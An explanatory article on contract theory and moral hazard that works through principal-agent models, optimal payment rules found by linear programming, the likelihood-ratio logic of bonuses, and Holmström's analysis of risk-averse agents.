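# Contract theory and moral hazard: designing incentives when the agent knows more than the principal

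## The principal, the agent and what the principal cannot see

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party can use an agreed payment rule to get good work or honest information from another party it cannot fully observe. For example, a homeowner hires a roofer to fix a leak. He can strip and relay the damaged section, which takes two days, or seal the visible crack in an hour, and the two repairs look the same from the ground. Whether the roof leaks that winter is only partial evidence of how well he did the work, because a careful repair can fail in a bad storm and a careless one can survive a mild season.

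The homeowner is the principal, who wants something done and offers the contract. The roofer is the agent, who accepts or refuses the contract and then acts. Agents can also be firms or AI systems. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a brand that pays an AI marketing agent according to profit or audience engagement, whereas AI providers now mostly charge by subscription or by the amount of text processed. In this literature, a contract is a rule, fixed in advance, that ties payment or approval to what the principal can observe. Smart contracts (programs that carry out agreed terms automatically) and contract law (which settles what promises a court will enforce) are different subjects.

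Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, sets out the usual order of moves. The principal offers a contract, and the agent either accepts it or takes his outside option, the next best thing he could be doing. If he accepts, he chooses an action the principal cannot see. That action and chance together produce an outcome, which she does see, and she pays him what the contract prescribes for that outcome. Real parties often bargain, but Carroll argues that an efficient bargain looks like the same take-it-or-leave-it offer made to an agent with a better outside option, so leaving bargaining out of the model loses little generality.

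In contract theory, the less informed party moves first and commits to terms. Economists use other models when the informed party moves first, as when a lawyer who knows whether her client is guilty decides how to argue before a judge. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) places such cases under persuasion and signalling.

### Hidden action and hidden information

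The homeowner faces a problem of hidden action, traditionally called moral hazard, in which the agent does something after contracting that the principal cannot observe. Suppose the careful repair costs the roofer 200 dollars in time and materials and the quick seal costs him almost nothing. The roof stays dry with probability 0.8 after careful work and 0.2 after the seal, and a dry winter is worth 1,000 dollars to the homeowner. Careful work creates 0.8 × 1,000 − 200 = 600 dollars of value on average, and the seal creates 200. Both people could gain from the careful repair, but a flat fee will not induce the roofer to do it. If she pays 300 dollars whatever happens, he keeps 300 by sealing the crack and 100 by doing the job properly. A fee of 500 changes those figures to 500 and 300. The difference is still 200 dollars because he receives the fee whichever repair he does.

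In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) says the problem arises when the principal cannot see the agent's action and that action only partly determines the outcome. If weather played no role, a leak would prove neglect and the principal could refuse to pay. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2016), in *Contract Theory*, adds that even seeing the action may not help her if she could not prove to a court what she saw.

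Flat fees are nevertheless common. Arrow's example is the physician, who fits the model of an agent almost perfectly but whose fee does not depend on whether the patient recovers. He thought that professional ethics, reputation and the cost of writing complicated contracts explained much of the difference between theory and practice, and that the models of his day left out all three.

In a problem of hidden information, the agent knows something before contracting that the principal does not. That private fact is the agent's type. The homeowner becomes the agent when she insures her roof, and the insurer is the principal. Suppose that storm damage costs 10,000 dollars, and that half the houses in town have sound roofs with a 1 per cent yearly chance of damage, while the other half have weak roofs with a 5 per cent chance. Owners know which kind they have, but the insurer knows only the proportions.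 The average house costs 300 dollars a year to cover, so the insurer posts a price of 300. Owners of sound roofs expect damage of only 100 dollars a year. If they will pay at most 150 for cover, they decline, and the remaining customers cost the insurer an average of 500 each. No single price lets the insurer cover both kinds of house without a loss. At 150 dollars everyone buys and the insurer loses an average of 150 per policy. At 500 it breaks even on the weak roofs, but owners of sound roofs go without cover, even though they would pay more than the 100 dollars it costs to provide. Arrow describes the same pattern in life insurance, where people who expect to die young buy more at a uniform premium and the rest buy less. The usual remedy is a menu, a set of contracts from which agents of different types choose.

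Insurers call this adverse selection, and many economists use the term for hidden information generally. Carroll mildly objects that the term often does not fit. A hotel that cannot tell which guests would pay for a better room has a hidden-information problem, but the selection is not adverse because the room costs the same to provide to any guest. He also shows that the boundary between the two problems depends on how the situation is described. If a worker's effort determines output exactly, and the worker's ability is the only thing the employer does not know, the apparent effort problem is really a hidden-information problem.

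### The two constraints

A contract must satisfy two conditions to work. We write t(x) for the payment after outcome x, c(a) for the agent's cost of taking action a, E[t(x) | a] for his expected payment if he takes action a, and u₀ for the value of his outside option.

The incentive compatibility constraint is the condition that the agent does best for itself by doing what the contract intends. If the intended action is a, then

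E[t(x) | a] − c(a) ≥ E[t(x) | a′] − c(a′) for every other action a′.

The participation constraint, which many authors call individual rationality, is the condition that the agent prefers the contract to refusing it:

E[t(x) | a] − c(a) ≥ u₀.

Suppose the homeowner pays 400 dollars after a dry winter and nothing after a leak. Careful work earns the roofer 0.8 × 400 − 200 = 120 dollars on average and the quick seal earns him 0.2 × 400 = 80, so he prefers to work carefully. If his outside option is worth zero, he takes the job. With a bonus of 300 dollars, the figures fall to 40 and 60, so he still takes the job but does the quick seal. A roofer with other work worth 150 dollars would turn down the 400-dollar bonus, even though he would have done the repair properly had he accepted. When two actions leave the agent equally well off, he is assumed by convention to pick the one the principal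 prefers, since a tiny extra payment would make him strictly prefer it.

Under hidden information the constraints have the same form, with a choice from the menu in place of an action. Let q(θ) be the quality, or the amount of cover, that the principal intends for type θ, let t(θ) now be the price the agent pays for it, and let u(q, θ) be what quality q is worth to that type. Incentive compatibility becomes

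u(q(θ), θ) − t(θ) ≥ u(q(θ′), θ) − t(θ′) for every other type θ′.

No type of agent gains by pretending to be another type. Participation requires that each type's payoff from the contract designed for it be at least as large as its outside option.

### First best and second best

The first best is the best outcome the principal can achieve when she sees everything. A homeowner who could watch the roofer all day would pay him 200 dollars for careful work and nothing for anything else, and would keep the whole 600 dollars of value. The second best is the best she can do when she cannot watch him. The 400-dollar bonus costs her 320 dollars on average and leaves her with 480, while the roofer gets the other 120. Economists call this 120 dollars an information rent, meaning earnings above the agent's outside option that he gets because the principal cannot see everything. A somewhat smaller bonus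 would still get him to work carefully and would reduce the rent, but not to zero.

Hidden action does not always create a gap between the two. Suppose the roofer cares only about his average income and has money in the bank. The homeowner can then pay him 400 dollars if the roof stays dry and charge him 600 if it leaks. On average, careful work brings him 320 − 120 − 200 = 0 and the quick seal loses him 400, while she ends up with 600 dollars whether or not the roof leaks. Carroll calls this selling the firm to the agent, because the agent in effect buys the result for a fixed price and bears all the consequences of his work.

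Few roofers would sign it. One obstacle is limited liability, a floor on what the agent can receive, or a ceiling on what the principal can take from it. The roofer may not have 600 dollars, or the law may not let her collect it. The other is risk aversion, the preference for a steady payment over a variable one with the same average. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences writes a risk-averse agent's payoff as

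E(t) − c(a) − ½ r Var(t),

where Var(t) is the variance of the payment and r measures how much he dislikes risk. With r = 0.001, the swing between +400 and −600 costs the roofer the equivalent of 80 dollars, and he will refuse unless she adds that much to the deal. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, makes the general point: the agent carries the risk, but the principal ultimately pays for it.

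Holmström lists two more situations in which the principal can reach the first best without watching the agent. In the first, chance plays no part, so the outcome reveals the action. In the second, chance plays a part, but some outcomes are impossible if the agent works properly. If a careful repair never leaked in its first month, a leak in that month would prove neglect, and a severe enough penalty for it would deter neglect. Most outcomes prove nothing, so the principal has to rely on evidence of varying strength.

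### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures that strength as the number of times more probable an observation is under one action or type than under another. A dry winter has probability 0.8 after careful work and 0.2 after the quick seal, so its likelihood ratio is 4. For a leak the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. An outsider who initially thought the two repairs equally likely would put the chance of careful work at 80 per cent after a dry winter and 20 per cent after a leak. If careful and careless roofers keep their vans equally clean, seeing a clean van has a ratio of 1 and would not change the outsider's estimate.

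An outcome can benefit the principal and still be evidence that the agent made less effort. In a worked example from Dütting and colleagues' 2026 introduction, moderate effort gives the principal a reward of 1 or 7 with equal probability, while high effort gives 1 with probability 1/6 and 7 with probability 5/6. A reward of 1 is better than nothing, but it is three times as likely after moderate effort as after high effort, so a principal who wants high effort has reason not to pay the agent when it occurs.

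Holmström shows that when an agent chooses between two levels of effort, the best contract pays more the higher the likelihood ratio of the result. This is surprising, as he noted, because the principal designed the contract to make the agent work and knows that it will, so she has nothing to infer from the result. The higher pay is there to deter shirking. An agent who shirks seldom produces the results that pay most, so rewarding those results widens the gap in expected pay between working and shirking at the least cost. *Delegated Classification*, a 2023 paper on paying others to train machine-learning models, shows that with two possible actions, its cheapest contract is equivalent to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classical result that the best test between two hypotheses is a cut-off on the likelihood ratio.

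### A short history

The phrase "moral hazard" comes from insurance. Pearson (2011), in *Moral Hazard and the Assessment of Insurance Risk in Eighteenth- and Early-Nineteenth-Century Britain*, describes how it troubled British insurers as commerce expanded beyond people who knew and trusted one another. The standard example was fire insurance, which makes owners less careful and gives a few of them a reason to burn down the building. People in other fields also worried about incentives before there was a mathematical theory of them. Adam Smith argued in the eighteenth century that sharecroppers had too little reason to improve the land, and that company directors would not watch over other people's money as carefully as their own.

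Kenneth Arrow brought the term "moral hazard" into health economics in 1963 to describe how insured patients use more care than uninsured ones. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that this was not immoral, because the patients were responding to a lower price as any buyer would. In *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, Grignon, Hurley and colleagues follow the dispute to the present. They think Arrow introduced the plainer terms "hidden action" and "hidden information" in 1984 only because he wanted words that applied beyond insurance, and they reject the common story that he was giving in to Pauly.

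The formal theory took shape in the 1970s. Ross (1973) stated the agency problem as one of choice under uncertainty, though he and other early authors mostly studied special cases in which the first best is achievable. James Mirrlees gave the first general treatment of effort in 1975. He found that a principal can sometimes come close to the first best by threatening an enormous penalty for results that would rarely occur if the agent worked properly. Limited liability rules this out. Bengt Holmström's 1979 paper set out the trade-off between incentives and risk in the form still used and showed which measures of performance belong in a contract. He shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Oliver Hart, who had studied what happens when the parties cannot write down every contingency and ownership must provide incentives that payment rules cannot. Research on hidden information had won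 earlier prizes, including those of 1996, 2001 and 2007.

### When the principal has only data

These models assume a principal who knows a great deal. The homeowner knew the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the insurer knew that half the roofs were weak. In Holmström's model the two parties hold the same beliefs about how effort affects results. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) repeats economists' long-standing objection that, in a complicated and changing world, it is hard to say where a common prior (a set of probabilities that both sides hold before any evidence arrives) would come from, or why they should share it.

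*Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) describes statistical contract theory as the design of agreements that pay according to statistical evidence, for parties who each pursue their own interest. The field began with *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates and colleagues, 2022), which built on Aleksey Tetenov's earlier analysis of drug approval. In the 2022 paper, the principal is a regulator and the agent is a drug company that may know whether its drug works. The company pays for a trial, and the data determine what it may earn. The regulator has to draw an inference from those data, but her standard of proof also affects which companies come forward, because a lax standard makes it worthwhile to test a useless drug and hope for a lucky result.

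A regulator with no prior cannot average over the drugs she expects to see. She can still ask for a guarantee that holds for each bad drug separately:

E[reward | P] ≤ cost of the trial, for every distribution of data P that a bad drug could produce.

This reverses the participation constraint, because the aim is now that some agents should gain nothing by taking part. Rewards that meet the condition, divided by the cost of the trial, are e-values, a measure of evidence used in statistics. Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts* that this is far from moral hazard. The agent's only action is to enter or stay out, the principal sees that choice, and the choice does not alter the distribution of the data. The agent's type is what is hidden. The guarantee therefore depends on an honest experiment. Ramdas assumes the principal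 can verify the experiment, and remarks that strategic manipulation of the data is arguably impossible to handle.

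## Hidden action: finding the cheapest payment rule

If the principal knows the probabilities, she can calculate her best contract. The standard model has finitely many actions and outcomes. Action i costs the agent cᵢ. Outcome j is worth rⱼ to the principal and occurs with probability qᵢⱼ when the agent takes action i. The principal sees the outcome but not the action, so the contract sets a payment tⱼ for each outcome j. Payments cannot be negative, which is the simplest form of limited liability. Both parties are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoffs.

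Let Rᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ rⱼ be the average reward from action i and Tᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ the average payment. The agent earns Tᵢ − cᵢ and the principal keeps Rᵢ − Tᵢ. These add up to Rᵢ − cᵢ, the value the action creates. The payments cancel out, so the contract changes the total only by changing which action the agent picks.

The model also includes an action that costs the agent nothing. Since no payment is negative, taking that action gives him at least zero, the value of his outside option. Any contract that satisfies the incentive compatibility constraint therefore also satisfies the participation constraint.

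The worked example in Dütting and colleagues' 2026 introduction, part of which appeared above, has three actions and three outcomes:

| Action | Chance of reward 0 | Chance of reward 1 | Chance of reward 7 | Cost | Average reward | Value created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| High effort | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

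Suppose the principal pays 1 for the middle outcome and 3 for the best one. The agent's expected payoff is then 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 1 from moderate effort and 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 3 − 2 = 2/3 from high effort. He chooses moderate effort, and she keeps an expected 4 − 2 = 2. She can't easily tell from these numbers whether to pay more, pay less or settle for moderate effort.

### One linear program for each action

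Economists had earlier tried to handle the agent's choice by requiring only that no small change of action would improve his payoff. James Mirrlees showed that this shortcut is generally invalid, because an action can beat its near neighbours and still lose to a distant one. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, proposed a different procedure. For each action in turn, find the cheapest payments that make the agent choose it. Then compare the principal's profit across the actions and take the highest. They allowed for an agent who dislikes risk, and with a risk-neutral agent the first step becomes a linear program, the problem of minimising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. For action i the program is

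minimise Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ

subject to Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼ tⱼ − cₖ for every other action k, and tⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome j.

Inducing no effort is trivial. The principal pays nothing and gets nothing.

The agent will choose moderate effort over doing nothing only if the average payment is at least 1. The principal can achieve this by paying 2 for the middle outcome and nothing otherwise. The agent would not choose high effort under this rule, because it would earn him 1/6 × 2 − 2, a loss. Paying 1 for either of the two better outcomes also works. Either way, the principal keeps 4 − 1 = 3.

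High effort is harder to induce because the agent must also prefer it to moderate effort. Write t₂ and t₃ for the payments on the middle and best outcomes. The constraint is

1/6 t₂ + 5/6 t₃ − 2 ≥ 1/2 t₂ + 1/2 t₃ − 1,

which simplifies to t₃ ≥ t₂ + 3. What matters is the gap between the two payments, so any payment for the middle outcome forces an equal increase in the payment for the best one. The cheapest solution is t₂ = 0 and t₃ = 3. High effort then earns the agent 5/6 × 3 − 2 = 0.5 and moderate effort earns him 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. By the usual convention he breaks the tie in the principal's favour. She pays 2.5 on average and keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

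The three profits are 0, 3 and 3.5, so the best contract pays 3 for the best outcome and nothing for anything else. The earlier attempt was the same except that it also paid 1 for the middle outcome, which lowered the principal's profit by 1.5 because it made moderate effort more attractive. A contract that gave the agent a fixed share of the reward would leave the principal with at most 3.

### The dual program

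Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, that reaches the same number from the other side. The dual for action i puts a weight λₖ ≥ 0 on each other action k:

maximise Σₖ λₖ (cᵢ − cₖ)

subject to Σₖ λₖ (qᵢⱼ − qₖⱼ) ≤ qᵢⱼ for every outcome j.

To see the connection, take any payments that induce action i. Multiply the incentive constraint for each action k by its weight and add the results:

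Σⱼ tⱼ Σₖ λₖ (qᵢⱼ − qₖⱼ) ≥ Σₖ λₖ (cᵢ − cₖ).

The dual's condition ensures that the left side is at most Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ, the average payment. Any permitted weights therefore give a lower bound on the cost of inducing the action, and the best weights give a bound equal to the lowest average payment that induces it.

For high effort in the example, the best weights are 2.5 on moderate effort and 0 on no effort. The bound is 2.5 × (2 − 1) = 2.5, which proves that no contract can induce high effort for less. The weights also measure what each alternative costs the principal. If the agent's cost of moderate effort fell by 0.1, she would have to pay 0.25 more on average. A small change in the cost or appeal of no effort would make no difference, because she already pays enough to rule it out.

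*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) also uses the program to show that, when the agent has n actions, some best contract has at most n − 1 positive payments. A linear program with m unknown payments has a solution at which m of its constraints hold with equality. At most n − 1 of these are incentive constraints, and each of the others sets a payment to zero. If the agent has three possible actions, the principal therefore needs to pay bonuses for at most two outcomes, even if she can tell a thousand apart.

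### The rent from limited liability

If the principal could see the action, she would pay the agent 2 for high effort and keep 4. Hidden action lowers her share to 3.5 and gives the agent an information rent of 0.5. The total surplus is 4 in both cases, so hidden action causes no efficiency loss in this example.

The agent gets the rent because the principal cannot charge him for a poor result. To induce high effort, she must pay him 3 more for the best outcome than for the middle one. Since payments cannot fall below zero, she can do this only by raising the top payment, which pushes his average pay above his cost. If she could fine him 0.5 for the middle outcome, she could pay 2.5 for the best one, and his average pay would be 5/6 × 2.5 − 1/6 × 0.5 = 2, which just covers his cost. A smaller fine would remove part of the rent, with each 0.1 of the fine saving the principal 0.1.

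Selling him the project, as in the roofer example, requires no calculation of fines. The agent pays 4 at the start and keeps the reward, so his net payment is −4, −3 or 3. High effort leaves him with 6 − 4 − 2 = 0 on average, moderate effort with −1 and no effort with −4. If he had the money, a risk-neutral agent would accept and work hard, and the principal would get 4 for certain.

The rent can also reduce the total value created. If the best outcome in the example is worth 5 instead of 7, high effort creates about 2.33 and moderate effort creates 2, so high effort is still better for the two of them together. The payments needed to induce each action stay the same because they depend on costs and probabilities, not on the value of the outcomes. The principal would keep 4.33 − 2.5 = 1.83 from high effort and 3 − 1 = 2 from moderate effort. She therefore chooses moderate effort, and the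 parties lose a third of a unit of value that they could have shared if the agent had been able to pay a fine.

### Actions that no contract can induce

For some actions, the linear program has no solution, however much the principal pays. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz showed in 1991 that a contract can induce an action if and only if no mix of the other actions produces the same outcome probabilities with lower average disutility to the agent.

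Sometimes no payment rule can get the agent to choose a particular action. The roofer from the previous section can do a quick seal, which costs him nothing and keeps the roof dry with probability 0.2, or a careful repair, which costs him 200 dollars and keeps it dry with probability 0.8. Suppose he can also do a middling repair, which costs 120 dollars and keeps the roof dry with probability 0.5. Tossing a coin between the quick seal and the careful repair would also keep the roof dry with probability 0.5, at an average cost of 100 dollars. With a bonus of B dollars for a dry winter, the middling repair earns him 0.5B − 120, while the quick seal earns 0.2B and the careful repair earns 0.8B − 200. The average of the last two is 0.5B − 100, which is always 20 dollars more than the middling repair earns, so at least one of them must earn him more than the middling repair. Adding a payment or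 fine after a leak would not help, because it would change his average payment equally under the coin toss and the middling repair.

The dual gives the same answer. Equal weights on the other two actions satisfy its condition however large they are, because the probabilities cancel. Each unit of total weight raises the lower bound on the payment by 20 dollars, so no finite payment can satisfy every bound. Dütting and colleagues also prove the converse in their 2024 survey. If the program has no solution, its dual has no upper limit, and the weights that make it grow, scaled to add up to one, are a cheaper mix of actions with the same outcome probabilities.

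A principal who wants the middling repair can get it if its cost falls below 100 dollars, or if she observes something else that distinguishes it from the coin toss, such as how much material the roofer bought. In practice, she may not mind being unable to get it. A cheaper mix with the same outcomes creates more value on average than the action it imitates, so at least one action in the mix creates more value than that action does. The condition therefore never excludes the action that creates the most value.

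### Two actions and the likelihood ratio

With only two actions, the bound on the number of payments implies that one bonus is enough. It remains to find which outcome should carry it. Suppose working costs the agent c and shirking costs nothing, and outcome j has probability qⱼ if he works and pⱼ if he shirks. If she pays only for outcome j, the incentive constraint requires a bonus of at least c/(qⱼ − pⱼ). On average a working agent then receives

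qⱼ c/(qⱼ − pⱼ) = c/(1 − 1/Lⱼ),

where Lⱼ = qⱼ/pⱼ is the likelihood ratio. This cost falls as the ratio rises, so the cheapest contract pays for the outcome with the highest ratio.

Splitting the bonus over several outcomes is never cheaper than paying it only for the outcome with the highest ratio. Under a split bonus, the principal can pay one dollar less for an outcome with a lower ratio and raise the payment for the highest-ratio outcome until an agent who works receives the same on average. An agent who shirks now receives less on average, because the highest-ratio outcome is relatively rarer for him. Working is therefore more attractive at no extra cost, so the principal can reduce the payment.

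The agent's rent under this contract is c/(L − 1), so a principal with weaker evidence can still induce effort but must pay a larger rent. For the roofer, careful work costs 200 dollars and a dry winter has a ratio of 4, so the rent is about 67 dollars. The smallest bonus that gets him to work carefully is 200/0.6, or about 333 dollars, compared with the 400 the homeowner paid before. If the ratio were 2, the rent would equal the cost of the work, and at 1.1 it would be ten times the cost.

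At the other extreme, some outcome might occur only if the agent works. In a 2019 tutorial, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen consider an outcome of this kind that has a tiny probability ε. The best contract pays c/ε when it happens and nothing otherwise, which leaves the agent no rent. If one careful repair in a thousand left some unmistakable trace, the homeowner could offer 200,000 dollars for the trace and nothing for a dry roof. This contract is optimal in the model because the model assumes that the roofer is risk neutral, and so accepts a 999 in 1,000 chance of working for nothing, and that the homeowner can pay the 200,000 dollars if the trace appears.

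The rule still holds if, as in the three-action example, the agent chooses between two levels of effort and doing nothing, and doing nothing always leads to an outcome that neither level of effort can produce. Between high and moderate effort, the likelihood ratio is 5/3 for the best outcome and 1/3 for the middle one, so a principal who wants high effort pays only for the best outcome. A principal who wanted moderate effort could pay for the middle outcome alone.

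### When better results earn less

The linear program doesn't require the agent's pay to rise with the principal's reward. In an example from Dütting and colleagues' survey, a salesperson sells nothing if he makes no effort. Moderate effort costs him 1 and leads to 3 sales with probability 1/3 and 12 sales with probability 2/3. High effort costs him 2 and leads to 9 sales with probability 1/3 and 12 with probability 2/3. Each sale is worth 1 to the company. The company's best contract pays him 6 for selling 9 units and nothing for selling 12.

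The cheapest contract pays the agent for making 9 sales, because only that result shows that he worked hard. Twelve sales are equally likely under both levels of effort, so they give no evidence about which one he chose.

If the salesperson can't discard orders, this contract leaves the company with 11 − 2 = 9, as much as if it could watch him. But as the 2018 paper points out, a salesperson with 12 orders has a reason to discard three of them. If he can do that, he always reports 9 sales and collects 6, and the company's profit drops from 9 to 3. The company could prevent this by requiring that pay never fall as sales rise. The cheapest way to induce high effort would then be to pay 3 for 9 or more sales, leaving the company with 8.

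Requiring that payments never fall as results improve can cost the principal much more in other cases. With n actions, Dütting and colleagues found cases in which the best contract earns the principal close to n − 1 times as much as the best contract that meets this requirement. The requirement also leaves the principal unable to induce some actions. Without it, an action is ruled out if a mix of other actions costs the agent less and produces the same results. With it, an action is also ruled out if the less costly mix produces better results.

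In another example from the 2018 paper, pay falls at the highest rewards even though higher rewards are always stronger evidence of costlier effort. There are four actions and six possible rewards: 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The best contract pays about 0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04 and 0 for them, respectively. The principal wants the second most costly action, and the top reward occurs only under the most costly one. Each payment helps balance one temptation against another, but the list would be difficult to explain to the person working under it.

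### Small errors in the probabilities

The other defect is that these contracts have no margin for error. *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks* (2023) proves that the best contract always lies on a boundary where the agent is about to switch to another action. Otherwise, the principal could reduce the payments slightly without changing the agent's choice. Her profit can jump at that boundary, so a slightly wrong contract can earn her much less than the best one.

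In the three-action example, suppose high effort leads to the best outcome with probability 0.82, but the principal believes it is 5/6, or about 0.833. She therefore offers 3 for the best outcome. High effort earns the agent 0.82 × 3 − 2 = 0.46, less than the 0.5 he gets from moderate effort, so he chooses moderate effort. Her profit is 2.5 instead of the 3.5 she expected. With the right figure she would have offered 3.125 and kept about 3.36, so an error of about 1.3 percentage points cost her about a quarter of the available profit.

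The payments are also sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities. The bonus c/(qⱼ − pⱼ) divides by the difference between two probabilities, so small errors matter most when that difference is small. For a roofer whose careful work costs 200 dollars, the bonus is 4,000 dollars if care raises the chance of a dry winter by 5 percentage points and 5,000 dollars if it raises it by 4. When two outcomes have nearly equal likelihood ratios, a slight revision of the estimates can move the whole payment from one to the other.

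Even a principal with perfect estimates faces the same difficulty if the agent does not choose perfectly. He may misread the contract or be unable to work out his best response. Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, therefore assume that he may take any action that earns him within δ of the best he could do, and that he takes the one that is worst for the principal. With rewards and costs between 0 and 1, they prove that a principal who could earn V from a perfect agent can still guarantee herself at least

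V − 2√δ + δ.

If V is 0.7 and the agent may be off by 0.01, the guarantee is 0.51. Because the bound depends on the square root of the error, even small mistakes can cause large losses in the worst case, and no better bound holds in general. The contract that achieves it moves each payment part of the way towards the principal's reward, so the agent has more to gain from the actions the principal prefers.

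A margin is cheaper in the three-action example. Raising the payment for the best outcome from 3 to 3.3 makes high effort better for the agent by 0.1 and costs the principal 0.25 on average. The agent would then still choose high effort if its true chance of the best outcome were 0.82. But the principal can't know how large a margin she needs without knowing how wrong her estimates might be.

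## Hidden action when the agent dislikes risk

Selling the project to an agent who dislikes risk is expensive, and a flat wage gives him no reason to work. The principal therefore has to decide how much of the risk the agent should bear.

Suppose the roofer has the payoff E(t) − c(a) − ½ r Var(t) from the first section, with r = 0.001, and the homeowner can fine him. The 333-dollar gap in pay that induces careful work exposes him to risk that is as bad for him as losing about 9 dollars, compared with 80 dollars if he buys the whole result. The homeowner can therefore pay him 276 dollars after a dry winter and charge him 58 after a leak. She pays 209 dollars on average and keeps 591, 9 less than in the first best. The roofer earns no information rent, so this loss comes entirely from the risk he bears.

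With only two outcomes, the incentive constraint sets the minimum gap between the payments. With many outcomes, different payment schedules can produce the same effort while exposing the agent to very different amounts of risk. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, derived the condition that the cheapest of these schedules must satisfy.

### Holmström's condition

Suppose the agent can choose any effort a in some range. The outcome x is the principal's revenue, and f(x|a) is its probability density when effort is a. Pay of t is worth u(t) to the agent, where u is a curve that flattens as pay rises, so an extra dollar matters less to him when he already earns a lot. Effort costs him c(a) in the same units. A risk-neutral principal maximises her average profit,

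∫ (x − t(x)) f(x|a) dx,

subject to the participation constraint

∫ u(t(x)) f(x|a) dx − c(a) ≥ u₀

and the incentive constraint. Holmström replaced the incentive constraint, which compares a with every other effort, by the requirement that the agent gain nothing from a very small change:

∫ u(t(x)) fₐ(x|a) dx = c′(a).

Here fₐ is the rate at which the density changes as effort rises. The left side is what the agent gains from a little more effort, and the right side is what that effort costs him.

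Now give the participation constraint a multiplier λ and the incentive constraint a multiplier μ, and add both to the principal's objective. For a given effort, the terms that involve the payment after outcome x are

−t f + λ u(t) f + μ u(t) fₐ.

The principal can choose the payment for each outcome separately, so the derivative with respect to t must be zero for each one:

−f + λ u′(t) f + μ u′(t) fₐ = 0.

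Dividing by u′(t) f gives Holmström's condition:

1/u′(t(x)) = λ + μ fₐ(x|a)/f(x|a).

The left side is the number of dollars needed to give the agent one more unit of utility after outcome x, and it rises with his pay. The ratio fₐ/f is the proportional change in the outcome's probability as effort rises. It replaces the likelihood ratio when the agent can vary his effort continuously. He earns more than a flat wage after outcomes that extra effort makes more likely, and less after outcomes that it makes less likely. Holmström interpreted the ratio as a benefit divided by a cost, since a large fₐ means a bonus for the outcome has a strong effect on effort, and a large f means the principal must often depart from a steady wage.

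If μ were zero, pay would be flat, but μ must be positive. Probabilities add up to one at every effort level, so the average of fₐ/f is zero and λ is the average of 1/u′(t). The covariance between u(t) and 1/u′(t) is therefore μ c′(a). Both rise with pay, so their covariance is positive whenever pay varies, and pay has to vary to induce any costly effort. A positive μ also means that the principal would like the agent to work harder than he does under her best contract.

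Risk aversion makes the single large bonus that suits a risk-neutral agent expensive, so the principal spreads the rewards and penalties over many outcomes.

### The repairman

In Holmström's example, a repairman looks after a machine that earns 1 per unit of time until it breaks down. Its running time x is exponentially distributed with mean a, the repairman's effort. A payment of t gives him utility 2√t, and effort lowers his utility by a². Holmström maximises the principal's profit plus λ times the repairman's utility, so λ is now a chosen welfare weight rather than the result of a particular outside option.

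For this distribution, fₐ/f = (x − a)/a², and for this utility function, 1/u′(t) = √t. The condition becomes

√t(x) = λ + μ (x − a)/a².

If the repairman chooses effort b under this contract, his payoff is 2λ + 2μ(b − a)/a² − b², which is greatest when b = μ/a². He therefore chooses the intended effort a only if μ = a³. Substituting this back, weighted welfare is

λ² + a − λa² − a⁴.

The last term is the cost of the risk in his pay. The best effort solves 4a³ + 2λa = 1, so with λ = 1/2 it is a = 1/2 and the contract is

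t(x) = (1/4 + x/2)².

If the principal could see the agent's effort, the a⁴ term would disappear. She would pay him a flat 1/4 and require an effort of 1. Weighted welfare would then be 3/4, compared with 9/16 when effort is hidden.

Because the example fixes a welfare weight, the two parties do not share this loss. The repairman's utility rises from 0 in the first best to 3/4, and the principal's profit falls from 3/4 to 3/16. Her loss from not seeing his effort is clearer if his utility stays at 3/4 in both cases. She would then earn about 0.32 if she could see his effort and 0.19 if she could not.

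The principal pays the repairman 1/16 if the machine fails at once, 1/4 after an average run and about 1.56 after a run four times the average. The penalties for early breakdowns are mild because such breakdowns are common even when he works properly. Long runs are much stronger evidence of effort, and after a run of more than about 2.9 the principal pays him more than the machine has earned.

### Which signals belong in the contract

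Suppose the machine can also fail because of a part that the repairman does not service, and the principal can tell which part failed. In Holmström's solution, if that other part fails at time t, the repairman is paid as much as if one of his own parts had failed at time t + a, where a is the average life of the parts he services. His pay still rises with the running time, because a longer run means that his own parts lasted longer.

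The general result is the informativeness principle, which Steven Shavell partly proved in the same year. A further signal y has value if and only if the likelihood ratio fₐ(x, y|a)/f(x, y|a) depends on y as well as x. Otherwise, x already contains all the evidence about effort, and basing pay on y would only add risk.

Even a very noisy signal has some value. If the principal attaches a small bonus of size z to good news, the improvement in incentives is proportional to z and the harm to the agent from the extra risk is proportional to z², so the benefit is larger when the bonus is small enough. The principal can also save money by checking the signal only after a bad outcome, or at random. But the principle does not determine how much a signal is worth, which may be less than the cost of collecting it. Holmström also warned that an informative signal may not help the principal if she can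 use only simple contracts, such as linear ones.

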